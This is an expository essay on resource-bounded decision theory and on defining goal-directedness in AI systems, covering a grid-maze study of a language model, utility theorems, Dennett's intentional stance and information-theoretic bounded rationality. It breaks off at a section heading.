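# Resource-bounded decision theory and the definition of goal-directedness in AI systems

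## What does it mean to say that a system has a goal?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it prefers some outcomes to others and cannot be sure which will follow. The standard theory assumes the agent has unlimited time to think, whereas resource-bounded decision theory weighs the benefit of a good choice against the information, computation or time needed to find it. AI safety researchers use these theories to work out whether a trained AI system is pursuing a goal, and which one. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, illustrates why this matters with a drone that can deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. Beliefs matter too, since a drone with a friendly goal will still deliver the pizza to a highway if its map mislabels the highway as the address.

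The question is awkward for real systems because they mostly succeed and sometimes fail. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI, on square grids with walls and a goal square. The model received each grid as text, with instructions to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, one move at a time. On 7×7 grids 97.3% of its moves were optimal, compared with 78.7% on 15×15 grids. In mazes with two equally short routes it reached the goal in 75.5% of runs, and in 71.4% when one route held a key that opened nothing.

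The evidence that the model has the goal of reaching the goal square is mixed. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference to its performance, which suggests that its moves depended on the goal rather than on a quirk of the layout. However, about a fifth of its moves on the largest grids were wrong, and in a grid that contained a useless key, three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key.

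Some of the mistakes may come from an inaccurate internal map. The researchers trained a small neural network to decode, from the model's internal activity, where the model placed itself, the walls and the goal. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because every map makes at least one of the four moves optimal, so some wrong moves will be right on an inaccurate map by chance. Still, a model that heads straight for where it takes the goal to be may still have a goal.

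### Policies, utilities and information

The grid is a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state and action. Here the states are squares, the actions are the four moves, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was.

A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. For example, at one square a policy might assign probability 0.7 to moving right and 0.1 to each of the other three moves.

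A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, higher for outcomes the agent prefers, such as 1 for ending on the goal square and 0 for ending anywhere else. *Expected utility* is the average of these numbers, weighted by how probable each outcome is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* compares two gambles. If utility is money, an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20 has an expected utility of −5 + 10 = 5. With a two-thirds chance of the loss and a one-third chance of the win, the expected utility is 0, so the agent prefers the even chance.

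Two more quantities measure uncertainty. The *entropy* of a policy P at a given square is −Σ P(a) log₂ P(a), summed over the actions a. It is 2 bits when all four moves are equally likely, 0 when one move is certain, and about 1.36 for the policy that goes right 70% of the time.

*KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one distribution departs from another:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) log₂ [P(a) / Q(a)]

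Levine explains KL divergence as the average extra surprise of an observer who expects moves to follow Q when they actually follow P. An observer who expects all four moves equally often, but watches the policy that favours right, has about 0.64 bits of extra surprise per move. The order of the two distributions matters. An observer who expects random moves and sees "right" every time has 2 bits of extra surprise per move. If the observer is instead certain of "right" and sees random moves, the extra surprise is infinite, because the observer gave zero probability to moves that happen.

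### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

None of this shows that an agent must have a utility function. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave conditions under which its preferences amount to one. They considered preferences between lotteries, meaning probability distributions over a fixed set of outcomes, and imposed four axioms:

- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
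- **Transitivity.** If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- **Continuity.** If it ranks B between A and C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to it as B. No outcome is so wonderful or so terrible that the slightest chance of it outweighs everything else.
- **Independence.** Mixing A and B, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery does not change which of them it prefers.

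If the preferences satisfy all four, there is a utility function u such that the agent weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has at least as high an expected utility. The function is unique apart from its zero point and unit. For any positive a and any b, au + b represents the same preferences, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures.

The theorem derives numerical utilities from an agent's preferences. An agent that satisfies the axioms behaves *as if* it were maximising expected utility, but it need not store those utilities or calculate with them.

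### Why a utility function is not enough

It is tempting to turn the theorem into a definition, so that a system has a goal if its behaviour maximises the expected value of some utility function. Many people in AI safety have expected capable systems to fit this description, partly because an agent with circular preferences will pay to trade its way round the circle. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that every behaviour fits it. (Others had noticed this before, as AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* points out.)

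If utility can depend on a robot's whole history and not just on how things end up, then even a robot that does nothing but twitch maximises some utility function. For every history h and action a, let U(h, a) be 1 if a is the twitch that this robot makes after h, and 0 otherwise. The robot gets 1 at every step, and no other policy could get more, so it maximises U. A robot that twitches at random also maximises a utility function, namely one that assigns every history the same value, because every policy then does equally well.

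This does not contradict von Neumann and Morgenstern, whose axioms leave open what counts as an outcome. If outcomes are entire histories, no outcome can recur, so choices that look inconsistent may be consistent. Suppose someone swaps an apple for a banana, the banana for a cherry and the cherry for an apple. These swaps form a cycle only if the final apple is the same outcome as the first.

The natural fix is to let utility depend only on the state of the world at a moment. The claim then excludes some behaviour. A robot that wanders a connected grid at random now maximises only a constant function, which is no goal at all. But the theorem doesn't justify this restriction, and some ordinary goals, such as keeping a promise or arriving by the shortest route, concern histories. Anyone who expects an AI system's goals to depend only on states, or on outcomes in some other narrow sense, needs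 a further argument based on how people build and train it.

U cannot predict the robot's behaviour, because it simply assigns a 1 to each thing the robot does, and nobody can write it down until they know what that is. The hypothesis that GPT-OSS-20B is trying to reach the goal square, however, correctly predicts most of its moves on grids that the model has not been shown before.

### Why optimality is too much to ask

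Naming the goal in advance prevents us from choosing one afterward to fit whatever the system did. We could then require that a system with that goal act optimally for it. But this standard is too strict. GPT-OSS-20B always moved optimally on grids without obstacles, while only 66.6% of its moves were optimal on the densest mazes, so the standard implies that it has the goal on open grids and loses it when walls are added. Arghal and colleagues more sensibly conclude that consistent failure may reflect limited ability rather than a missing goal. They also tested grids where the agent sees only nearby squares, and found that even GPT-5.1-Thinking, a far stronger model, retraced its steps needlessly and headed for known dead ends.

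No improvement in models will close this gap completely. An ideal agent updates its beliefs perfectly on all its evidence and picks the best of all available plans. If an agent can choose among four moves at each step, there are about a trillion possible sequences of twenty moves. On a grid, a good search algorithm can find the best sequence without checking them all, but most real-world problems have no such shortcut.

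Acting as the ideal requires can also be foolish. The statistician Leonard Savage, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, imagined a person who must bet on a remote digit of π. That digit follows from what the person already knows, so the classical theory requires them to compute it, even if the computing costs more than the prize. Savage wondered whether anyone could amend the theory to allow for the cost of thinking, but suspected that this would lead to paradox.

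### Dennett's stance and Simon's bounds

Two older ideas offer a way between these definitions. One is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, which means predicting a system's behavior by treating it as having beliefs and desires and acting rationally on them. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) explains it by asking how a person might predict a chess computer's moves. From the *physical stance*, they would trace the machine's electrical state, and from the *design stance*, they would work through its program. Neither is practical for a good chess machine. From the intentional stance, they would work out the best move, given the aims of chess and the information the machine has, and expect the machine to make it. The same method can predict what a mouse will do when it sees a cat at one hole and cheese at another, without any knowledge of mouse brains.

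Ten years later, in *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) made successful prediction the only test. Any system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" in this way has beliefs and desires in the fullest sense. Representability alone does not give the twitching robot that status, because U cannot be used to predict the robot's behaviour in advance.

The test can still seem too generous, because Dennett applies the strategy to thermostats and even to lightning, which an electrician described to him as wanting the best way to ground. The 1971 paper includes a condition that helps, which is that the intentional stance is worth adopting when prediction from the physics or the design is impractical. Nobody needs the stance to predict what a thermostat will do. Levine describes a thermostat wired to an air conditioner, so that it cools the room further whenever the temperature drops.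 An observer who has looked at the wiring will predict this correctly, but one who credits the thermostat with a desire for warmth will not.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, read Dennett as holding that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is an agent, only a degree to which the description fits it. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. Dennett himself is less sceptical. He calls belief a perfectly objective phenomenon, though one that can be seen only by someone who predicts a system's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it. That seems right up to a point, because once an observer has chosen a candidate goal and a rival prediction, it is a matter of fact which of them forecasts better. But the observer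 has to use judgement in choosing the candidates, and Rajcic and Søgaard's worry about vague or coarse goals applies most strongly to that choice.

Dennett's strategy starts by assuming that a system is perfectly rational, then weakens that assumption when the system falls short. Applying the strategy to GPT-OSS-20B requires knowing how far to weaken the assumption and in what way, which Dennett doesn't say. He mentions limited powers of inference, says they raise "particularly knotty problems of interpretation", and sets them aside.

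Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, studied those limits. In 1955 he proposed replacing the all-knowing agent of economic theory with one whose behaviour is compatible with the information and computing capacity that real organisms have. This is called *bounded rationality*. Simon was interested in how agents decide, whereas Dennett's test depends only on whether predictions come true, so the two do not automatically fit together. But the intentional stance lacks a way to predict how a system with a given goal and limited ability will behave, including its mistakes, and a model of a bounded agent can supply one.

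Given such a forecast, an agent's errors can be evidence about its goal. A limited agent that is trying to reach the goal square should make more errors as grids get larger and have more walls, and GPT-OSS-20B does. Its errors also lean towards a useless key, which limited ability in general does not predict. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt.

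### What a usable criterion has to do

A criterion for having a goal must exclude some systems. Maximising a utility function is not enough, because the twitching robot does so with U, which rewards its twitching. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) built a measure on Dennett's idea and proved that a policy of uniformly random actions scores zero. A system also scores zero with respect to any utility function that its actions cannot affect. Someone must still limit which utility functions are considered, because if U were included, a robot that twitches in a fixed pattern would get the maximum score.

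The criterion must also allow for incompetence. MacDermott and colleagues do this by modelling what an agent with a given utility function would do at every attainable level of success, explicitly to avoid assuming that only optimal agents have goals. But a criterion that lets an observer explain any failure by weakness or a false belief is too forgiving, because the observer can then attribute any goal to any system. Dennett notes that people do reach for such excuses before they question a system's rationality.

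Finally, a criterion for having a goal must be computable from data that people can obtain. This is difficult even for a model whose internals are open to inspection. After GPT-OSS-20B writes out its reasoning, it gives one move a probability close to 1, which hides how uncertain it was earlier. Arghal and colleagues therefore estimated its policy by counting its moves over ten runs on each grid. This is feasible for a few hundred small grids but not for every situation that a deployed model might meet, so we cannot use a criterion that requires the complete policy to determine whether such a model has a goal.

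## How does an agent choose when information has a cost?

Savage suspected that a theory that accounted for the effort of thinking would run into paradox, and the obvious version does. In the early 2010s, Pedro Ortega, Daniel Braun and colleagues, who work across machine learning and neuroscience, developed a theory that avoids the problem. It predicts how often an agent will make each choice, given a goal, a default way of behaving and a level of ability. Dennett's intentional stance doesn't provide such a prediction.

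### The regress

Suppose that each policy π has a utility U(π), and that finding out how good it is costs C(π). The difference U(π) − C(π), which it seems natural for the agent to maximise, is just another utility function, as Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) point out in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*. An agent that maximises it exactly is still perfectly rational, but is solving a different problem. Solving that problem also takes thought, and the agent ought to subtract the cost of that thought as well, and so on without end. The new problem is also typically harder than the old one. Before computing the digit of the number π, Savage's bettor would have to estimate how long the computation will take, and before that, decide whether that estimate is worth making.

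Later work supports the complaint about difficulty. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) treats each step of a search as an action that uses computation, and it gives equations for the best sequence of steps. Solving those equations is generally as hard as the original search.

An agent can still reason roughly about its own thinking, as a chess player does when saving time for a critical move. Ortega and colleagues accept this and deny only that such reasoning can define what it means to choose well with limited resources.

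*Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) describes an agent that tries only to maximise its utility, U. At some point the agent unexpectedly runs out of time or some other resource and has to act on whatever plan it has. An outside observer can then describe the result as a compromise between utility and cost, although the agent never weighed one against the other. Ortega and Braun make this a requirement: the agent "must not be able to reason about his constraints".

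However, an "as if" description is easy to give, since even the twitching robot acts as if it were maximising something. To explain behaviour, the theory needs a definite information cost that is set independently of that behaviour.

### What a search costs

Ortega and colleagues model deliberation as a random search, like looking for a long straw in a huge, disordered pile. The agent draws a possibility at random, checks whether it falls in a target set, and draws again if it does not. If each draw succeeds with probability p, the agent needs 1/p draws on average, so a target set that covers 1% of the pile takes an average of 100 draws.

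They then ask what function f(p) could measure the difficulty of hitting the target, and impose three conditions:

- **Continuity.** A slight change in p changes the cost only slightly.
- **Monotonicity.** Rarer targets cost more.
- **Additivity.** If the agent narrows the possibilities in two stages, with success probabilities p and q, the cost of the whole is the sum of the costs of the stages: f(pq) = f(p) + f(q).

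Only a logarithm satisfies all three. Writing p as e^(−t) turns multiplication of probabilities into addition of t's, and the only continuous functions that respect addition are multiples of t. Rarer targets cost more, so the multiple is positive:

f(p) = −(1/β) log p

The logarithm is natural, so information is in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The inverse temperature β is the number of nats the agent will use to gain one unit of utility.

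This argument depends mainly on additivity, which is open to question. The cost is proportional to the logarithm of the expected number of draws, not to the number itself. Finding a one-in-a-million target therefore costs only twice as much as finding a one-in-a-thousand target, even though it takes a thousand times as many draws. That is reasonable if the agent can discard half of the remaining possibilities at each step, since it could then find one item in a million in about 20 steps. But the pile of straw has no order that would make such a search possible.

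### The free energy functional

Now let the draws be options. The agent draws option x with probability Q(x), its reference policy, and accepts it with probability a(x). Any given draw succeeds with probability p = Σ Q(x)a(x), and the agent ends up choosing x with probability P(x) = Q(x)a(x)/p. Rearranging this gives, for every option,

−log p = −log a(x) + log [P(x)/Q(x)]

Averaging over the agent's final choices and dividing by β splits the cost of the search in two:

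total cost = Σ P(x) · [−(1/β) log a(x)] + (1/β) KL(P‖Q)

The first part is the average cost of getting each particular option accepted. The second is an extra charge because the agent does not know in advance which option it will end up with. Ortega and colleagues define the utility of an option as a constant minus its own acceptance cost, so that options which are easy to accept have high utility. Minimising the total cost is then the same as maximising the *free energy functional*, a name borrowed from physics:

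F(P) = Σ P(x)U(x) − (1/β) KL(P‖Q)

In words, this is expected utility minus information cost.

The functional does not depend on defining utility as a kind of low cost, which is an odd definition given that most people think they want things for other reasons. In *Bounded rational decision-making from elementary computations that reduce uncertainty*, Gottwald and Braun (2019) treat utilities and probabilities as separate from the start. They look for the highest expected utility an agent can achieve without exceeding a fixed KL divergence from Q. This gives the same functional, with 1/β as the Lagrange multiplier that enforces the limit.

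For positive β, the policy that maximises F is

P(x) = Q(x) exp(βU(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ Q(x) exp(βU(x))

Substituting any policy P′ into F gives (1/β) log Z − (1/β) KL(P′‖P). KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are the same, so P gives a higher F than any other policy. The maximum, (1/β) log Z, is the value of the whole decision to the agent, meaning that the agent would be indifferent between facing the decision and receiving that much utility for certain.

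This P is the bounded-rational policy. The agent starts from its default probabilities, multiplies each one by a factor that grows exponentially with utility, and rescales them to sum to 1. The agent sometimes makes mistakes, but those that lose more utility are rarer.

### A choice among three options

If an agent has three options with utilities 0, 1 and 2, and its reference policy gives each a probability of one third, the exponential factors at β = 1 are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each factor by the total gives probabilities of about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67.

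| β | Probability of utility 0 | Probability of utility 1 | Probability of utility 2 | Expected utility | KL divergence (nats) | Information cost | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 1.07 | 0.003 | 0.03 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1.58 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| 5 | 0.00005 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 1.99 | 1.06 | 0.21 | 1.78 |

At β = 1, an agent that kept to its default would get an expected utility of 1 with no information cost. One that always took the best option would get 2, minus an information cost of log 3 (about 1.10), for a net of 0.90. The policy in the middle row does better than both, with a net of 1.31. At β = 5, the agent moves about four times as far from its default as at β = 1, but its total information cost is lower because the cost per nat is a fifth as large.

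As β grows without limit, the agent becomes certain to pick the best option, like the perfect optimiser of classical theory. As β falls to zero, it stays at its default. The formula also works for negative β, where P minimises F instead of maximising it. At β = −1, the probabilities in the middle row reverse order, and the agent picks the worst option two thirds of the time. Few agents behave this way, but negative values are useful for describing what an agent expects from its surroundings.

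### Rejection sampling

The derivation also gives an algorithm, called *rejection sampling*, that produces exactly the bounded-rational policy. The agent fixes a target utility U* at least as high as the best option's, draws an option x from Q, and accepts it with probability exp(β[U(x) − U*]). If it rejects the option, it draws again. In the example, with β = 1 and U* = 2, the agent accepts the worst option 14% of the time when it is drawn, the middle one 37% of the time and the best one always. It needs two draws on average, compared with 1.1 at β = 0.1 and almost three at β = 5.

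The saving is much larger when there are many options. Ortega and colleagues simulated an agent choosing among a million policies whose utilities were the squares of evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1. The number of policies it inspected grew roughly in proportion to β. At β = 10, the formula gives about 19 inspections and an average utility of 0.89, compared with 0.33 for a policy picked at random. Adding more policies doesn't change these figures as long as the mix of utilities stays the same. A perfect optimiser would have to inspect all million policies, because it cannot know which is best without comparing them all.

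Rejection sampling does not quite fit the interruption account, because the agent stops when it accepts an option rather than when it runs out of time, and its acceptance rule already contains β. The agent also has to know roughly the utility of the best option, U*. If it sets U* too high, it still chooses with the right probabilities but wastes draws.

A second model, from Ortega and Braun, is closer to the story. An agent draws numbered balls from an urn, remembers the largest number so far, and stops after m draws. Ortega and Braun prove that the agent's choices approach a bounded-rational policy as m grows, with m in the role of β. This result is weaker than it sounds, because both policies are almost certain to pick the best option when m is large. With two draws from the three-option example, the agent gets utilities 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.11, 0.33 and 0.56, while the bounded-rational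 policy with the same expected utility gets them with probabilities 0.14, 0.28 and 0.58.

The gap is small here but can be larger. If the best option were worth 100 instead of 2, the urn agent would choose the same way, because it only checks which number is larger. The bounded-rational agent at β = 1 would almost always choose the best option. So an agent that is simply stopped early does not, in general, behave as the formula predicts. The formula is more convincing as a description of choices than as an account of the process behind them.

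### Decisions in sequence

Most decisions lead to further decisions. Ortega and colleagues handle this with a tree, in which each position s offers moves x with reference probabilities Q(x|s) and immediate rewards R(x|s). They work backwards from the end, giving each position the value

F(s) = (1/β) log Σ Q(x|s) exp(β[R(x|s) + F(sx)])

where sx is the position that move x leads to. At each position the agent then makes a one-step choice, with R(x|s) + F(sx) as the utility of each move.

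The value passed back is the free energy of the later choice, not its expected utility, so an agent with a low β, for which information has a higher cost, tends to avoid situations in which it has a lot to decide. Suppose an agent with β = 1 must first pick between two doors. One leads to a certain utility of 1.5, the other to the three options above. Behind the second door the agent would get 1.58 on average, but subtracting the information cost of 0.27 leaves a value of only 1.31. If its default treats the doors alike, it picks the first door about 55% of the time. At β = 5, the second door is worth 1.78, and the agent picks it 80% of the time.

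Each position can have its own β, including positions where the environment moves. At those positions, Q represents the agent's beliefs about the environment. Ortega and Braun (2011) show in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* that familiar decision rules are special cases. With infinite β for the agent and zero for the environment, the agent maximises ordinary expected utility. A negative β for the environment makes the agent cautious, so it places less value on gambles with variable results. If the environment's β is minus infinity, the agent prepares for the worst case, as game theory recommends against a perfect opponent.

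Ortega and colleagues apply this to a puzzle from the economist Daniel Ellsberg. People can bet on a ball drawn from a box whose mix of black and white balls they know, or from one whose mix they don't know. Most choose the known box when black wins, and again when white wins. No single estimate of the unknown mix explains both choices, but a negative β for that mix does, because the agent then expects it to be unfavourable whichever colour wins.

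### Is this a cost of computing?

KL divergence measures how far an agent ends up from its default, not how much computation it used to get there. If a chess program calculates for an hour and then plays its default move, the information cost is zero. Another program may follow a one-line instruction to play a bizarre move, which has a large information cost but takes almost no processing. Ortega and Braun left to future work the question of how information cost relates to the time and memory an algorithm uses. Three years later, Ortega and colleagues acknowledged that they still did not know.

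The 2012 paper does give a physical reason to expect some link between information and work. When a piston pushes a single gas molecule, in a box at constant temperature, into a fraction p of the space, this takes work proportional to −log p and provides −log p of information about where the molecule is. Ortega and Braun suppose that the same relation holds for coins, doors and trains, with a larger constant for each. They may be right, but the constant then contains everything that distinguishes an efficient machine from a wasteful one, which is mostly what someone estimating computing costs wants to know.

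Gottwald and Braun give the fullest answer. They define a cost as any function that rises with every small shift of probability towards options the agent already favours relative to its default. Many functions qualify, but KL divergence (up to a constant factor) is the only one for which the costs of a decision's stages always add up to the cost of the whole decision. Under the other costs in a broad family, deciding in one go can cost more than deciding in stages. They therefore suggest that KL divergence is the part of the cost that the agent cannot avoid by using a better strategy.

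An agent that looks up one entry among a million goes from no idea where it is to certainty, a KL divergence of about 20 bits. If the entries are in order, the agent can find the target in about 20 comparisons by repeatedly checking the middle of the remaining entries, but if they are not, it must read half a million entries on average. KL divergence matches the number of steps in the first search and greatly underestimates the second. It is best treated as a lower limit on cost, and even that is only partly established, since Gottwald and Braun leave open when a cost can be split into KL divergence plus a non-negative term.

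They also prove that, with the utilities and the default fixed, raising β moves the bounded-rational policy further from the default as measured by every cost in their class, not just by KL divergence. This preserves part of the original interpretation, because β can still rank an agent's performances from less to more effort even if nats are the wrong unit.

The ranking fails when problems differ in difficulty. If two decisions have the same utilities and the same default, the formula predicts the same choices at a given β, even if the utilities are much harder to work out in one of them. People offered £100 or £101 rarely take the smaller amount, but they would take it much more often if they had to do a long sum to find each amount.

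No single β fits GPT-OSS-20B's results in the grid experiments if the utility of a move is minus the number of steps still needed after it and the default treats all four moves alike. On an open square with two best moves, each of the other moves loses two steps, and a β of about 3.45 matches the model's 99.9% accuracy. Every wrong move in a maze loses at least one step, so the same β predicts at least 91% accuracy on every square. The model's actual accuracy on the densest mazes was about two thirds. An observer can fit both results by lowering β for the mazes, but β then partly measures the maze.

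Information is also an unreliable guide to which computations are worth doing. Tuisov proves that an agent which always picks the most informative computation can get an arbitrarily small fraction of the improvement available from a better pick. It may work out which of two nearly equal options is better, even though the choice hardly affects the outcome. The most informative computation is also the most useful when the task is to predict something and the score is the logarithm of the probability given to the truth, but most decisions are not like that. This is consistent with the free energy functional, which counts information only as a cost, but it is another reason not to measure the usefulness of thinking in nats.

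### Where the default comes from

The information cost also depends on Q, which theorists choose in different ways. *The Efficiency of Human Cognition Reflects Planned Information Processing* (2020) interprets KL divergence as the fewest bits needed to express a new plan in terms of an old one, which makes sense if the agent has an old plan. If it doesn't, theorists often use a uniform Q, which gives every action the same probability. In *A space of goals*, Archer, Catenacci Volpi and colleagues (2021) object that this overstates the cost for an agent whose goal is always to the north or east, since half of the available moves are never relevant. If the agent goes north and east equally often, its information cost is 1 bit per move when Q is uniform over all four directions, and zero when Q is uniform over north and east alone.

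Gottwald and Braun calculate that, for an agent that faces many situations, the default requiring the least information processing is the average of the agent's policies across those situations, weighted by how often each occurs. With this default, the amount of processing depends only on how much the agent's actions vary with its situation. However, the agent has to learn how common each situation is to choose this default.

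KL divergence also becomes infinite if the agent does anything that its default rules out. Evans, Ardon and Ganesh (2025), in *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints*, encountered this problem with data from an experiment in which groups of four people decided how many of 40 tokens to give to a common pool. When they used a player's past contributions as the default, the cost was generally infinite. They also found that most players changed their contribution by fewer than five tokens from one round to the next. KL divergence cannot represent this reluctance to make large changes, because it ignores how close two actions are, so they propose a cost that takes distance into account. Gottwald and Braun intend the cost to be infinite, since the agent cannot return to an option it has eliminated. This is plausible within a single deliberation, but less so for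 habits.

The choice of default affects what goal we attribute to a system. For example, an observer could explain GPT-OSS-20B's pull towards the useless key by saying that the model gives the key some utility, or that its default is a habit of favouring keys, which it does not deliberate enough to overcome. Only the first explanation adds a goal, but at a fixed β both can predict exactly the same moves.

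### One parameter for every limitation

Ortega and colleagues' central assumption is that all limits on an agent's deliberation, whatever their source, reduce to the single number β. Ellsberg's boxes show that β can also represent distrust. In *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Ortega and Lee (2014) prove that maximising the free energy functional is equivalent to playing against an imaginary adversary. The agent picks a policy, and the adversary then changes the payoff of each option, incurring a penalty that rises exponentially. In the three-option example at β = 1, the adversary's best response is to add 1.31 to the worst option, add 0.31 to the middle one and subtract 0.69 from the best, which makes every option worth 1.31. An agent with unlimited computing power that feared such an adversary would make the same choices as the bounded agent,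 so choices that fit the formula are not by themselves evidence of limited computation.

Later work allows more than one β. Gottwald and Braun give each stage of a decision its own β, and *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) does the same for each unit in a network of decision-makers. This is more realistic for a system that perceives accurately but plans badly, but it also gives an observer more ways to explain away a failure. Ortega and colleagues show that one can change the β at every position in a decision tree and adjust the rewards to compensate, leaving the agent's policy unchanged. The agent's choices alone therefore cannot determine both β and the rewards, and interpreting β as a measure of resources requires independent evidence of what those resources were.

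## What other ways are there to charge for thinking?

The free energy functional penalises an agent for departing from its default, regardless of how much computation the departure took. Other theories penalise running time, mental effort or attention to the world. The theories also differ on who does the optimising, and only some make predictions that observation could falsify.

### Computation as the cost

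Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian, both computer scientists, gave the job of optimising to the designer. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), they start with a machine M, an environment E and a utility function U. Each program that M can run leads to some behaviour in E, and that behaviour has an expected utility, V. The *bounded-optimal* program is the one with the highest:

l* = argmax V(l, M, E, U), over all programs l that M can run

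Thinking counts against a program only by making it act later, so the definition needs no separate charge for it. For example, a mail-sorting machine has limited time for each letter, so a slower but more accurate way of reading addresses may do worse overall. The definition also avoids the regress, because the program doesn't have to reason about how long its own reasoning takes. Something else, such as an engineer, evolution or a training process, has to find the program.

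To show that a program is not bounded-optimal, an observer must find a better program for the same machine. This requires knowing M, E and U, and behaviour alone reveals none of them. If every program that can run on its machine makes it twitch, the twitching robot is bounded-optimal for any goal. The standard can also be too strict. If M is GPT-OSS-20B's architecture and the program is its weights, the model is almost certainly not bounded-optimal for reaching grid squares, since OpenAI trained it for many other things, but this doesn't show that it lacks that goal.

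In *Resource-Rational Analysis* (2020), Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths turned the idea into a method for explaining human thought. A researcher states the problem that a mental ability solves, lists the algorithms the mind might use, and estimates how much time or effort each takes. The researcher then works out which algorithm best balances accuracy against time and effort, compares its predictions with what people do, and revises the assumptions if the fit is poor. In this theory, evolution and learning do the optimising.

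One application is to anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay close to the number they started from. If each adjustment takes time and helps less than the one before, it is best to stop while some bias remains. In 2018, Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues tested this by varying the penalties for time and error separately. As they predicted, people adjusted further when the penalty for error was higher and less far when the penalty for time was higher.

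When a resource-rational explanation fails, the researcher has to decide whether to revise the assumed goal, the set of algorithms or the penalties for computation. In experiments, the researcher can usually treat the goal as known, because participants are paid to be accurate. Someone trying to discover a system's goal can't do this.

Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass's decision theory with costly computation (2010) lets almost anything count as a cost. An agent chooses among Turing machines, which are idealised computer programs. Its utility depends on the state of the world, the machine's output and the machine's *complexity*, which can be running time, memory or even the trouble of switching from another machine. Suppose the agent gets $10 for correctly saying whether a long number is prime, loses $10 for a wrong answer and gets $1 for declining to answer. If a guess is no better than a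 coin toss, declining is best whenever working out the answer costs more than $9. The theory makes the allowance for the cost of thinking that Savage wanted for his bettor, but it assumes that choosing the machine costs nothing.

Under this theory, some games lose their equilibrium. Rock-paper-scissors normally has one in which both players move at random, but it has none if the theory penalises randomising more than playing a fixed move. The theory is far too flexible to serve as a criterion for goals, because an observer can make any behaviour look optimal for any goal by assuming that the program behind it carries no penalty and every other program carries a very large one. Only an independent measure of complexity would prevent this.

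*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) measures work and information separately. It defines a system's *grasp* as the performance it can reach at each budget of computational work, with a fixed allowance of outside information. This brings out a difficulty for any charge on computation, because earlier work can reduce the work needed later. A chess engine with a table of solved endgames finds the right move almost at once, but filling the table took a great deal of computation. The charge also depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. If a language model runs inside a program that checks its answers and makes it try again, the checking may or may not count as the system's own work. Grasp measures how well a system does a task that an evaluator has picked, so it measures capability, not what the system is trying to do.

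### Attention as the cost

Economists more often penalise an agent for learning about the world. In the theory of *rational inattention*, which Christopher Sims introduced, an agent decides what to learn before it acts, and the penalty depends on how closely its actions track the state of the world. The usual measure is *mutual information*, which is the KL divergence between the agent's policy in each state and its average policy over all states, averaged over those states. Sims gave the agent a fixed capacity for information. Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay instead let it acquire as much as it likes, with a constant penalty per nat. They found that it then follows the bounded-rational policy in each state, except that the default Q is now the agent's own average policy, which it also optimises.

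Suppose an agent with β = 1 bets on which of two states holds, and gets a utility of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the states are equally likely, it is right 73% of the time. If the first state has a probability of 0.6, the agent bets on it 72% of the time overall. If that probability is above about 0.73, the agent always bets on the first state and learns nothing. With a fixed, uniform default, it would still bet on the unlikely state 73% of the times that state occurred.

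Because theorists can no longer choose Q to suit the data, this model is easier to refute. If the states and utilities are known, only β is left to fit. Mark Dean and Nathaniel Neligh ran an experiment that puts pressure on it, and Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, reanalysed the data. In each round, people saw 100 red and blue balls and had to say whether 49 or 51 of them were red, which were equally likely. A right answer earned between 5 and 95 points, each worth a 1% chance of a cash prize. These are the shares of all rounds at the lowest and highest rewards:

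| Answer | 5 points, 49 red | 5 points, 51 red | 95 points, 49 red | 95 points, 51 red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "49 red" | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| "51 red" | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

People were right 67% of the time when the reward was 5 points and 75% of the time when it was 95. In Matějka and McKay's model, the logarithm of the odds of being right is β times the reward, so β is about 0.14 per point at the low reward and 0.012 at the high one. If β had been 0.14 at both rewards, people would almost never have been wrong when the reward was 95 points. The table pools 52 people, so differences between them could account for some of the gap between the two values of β.

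### The Caplin–Dean test

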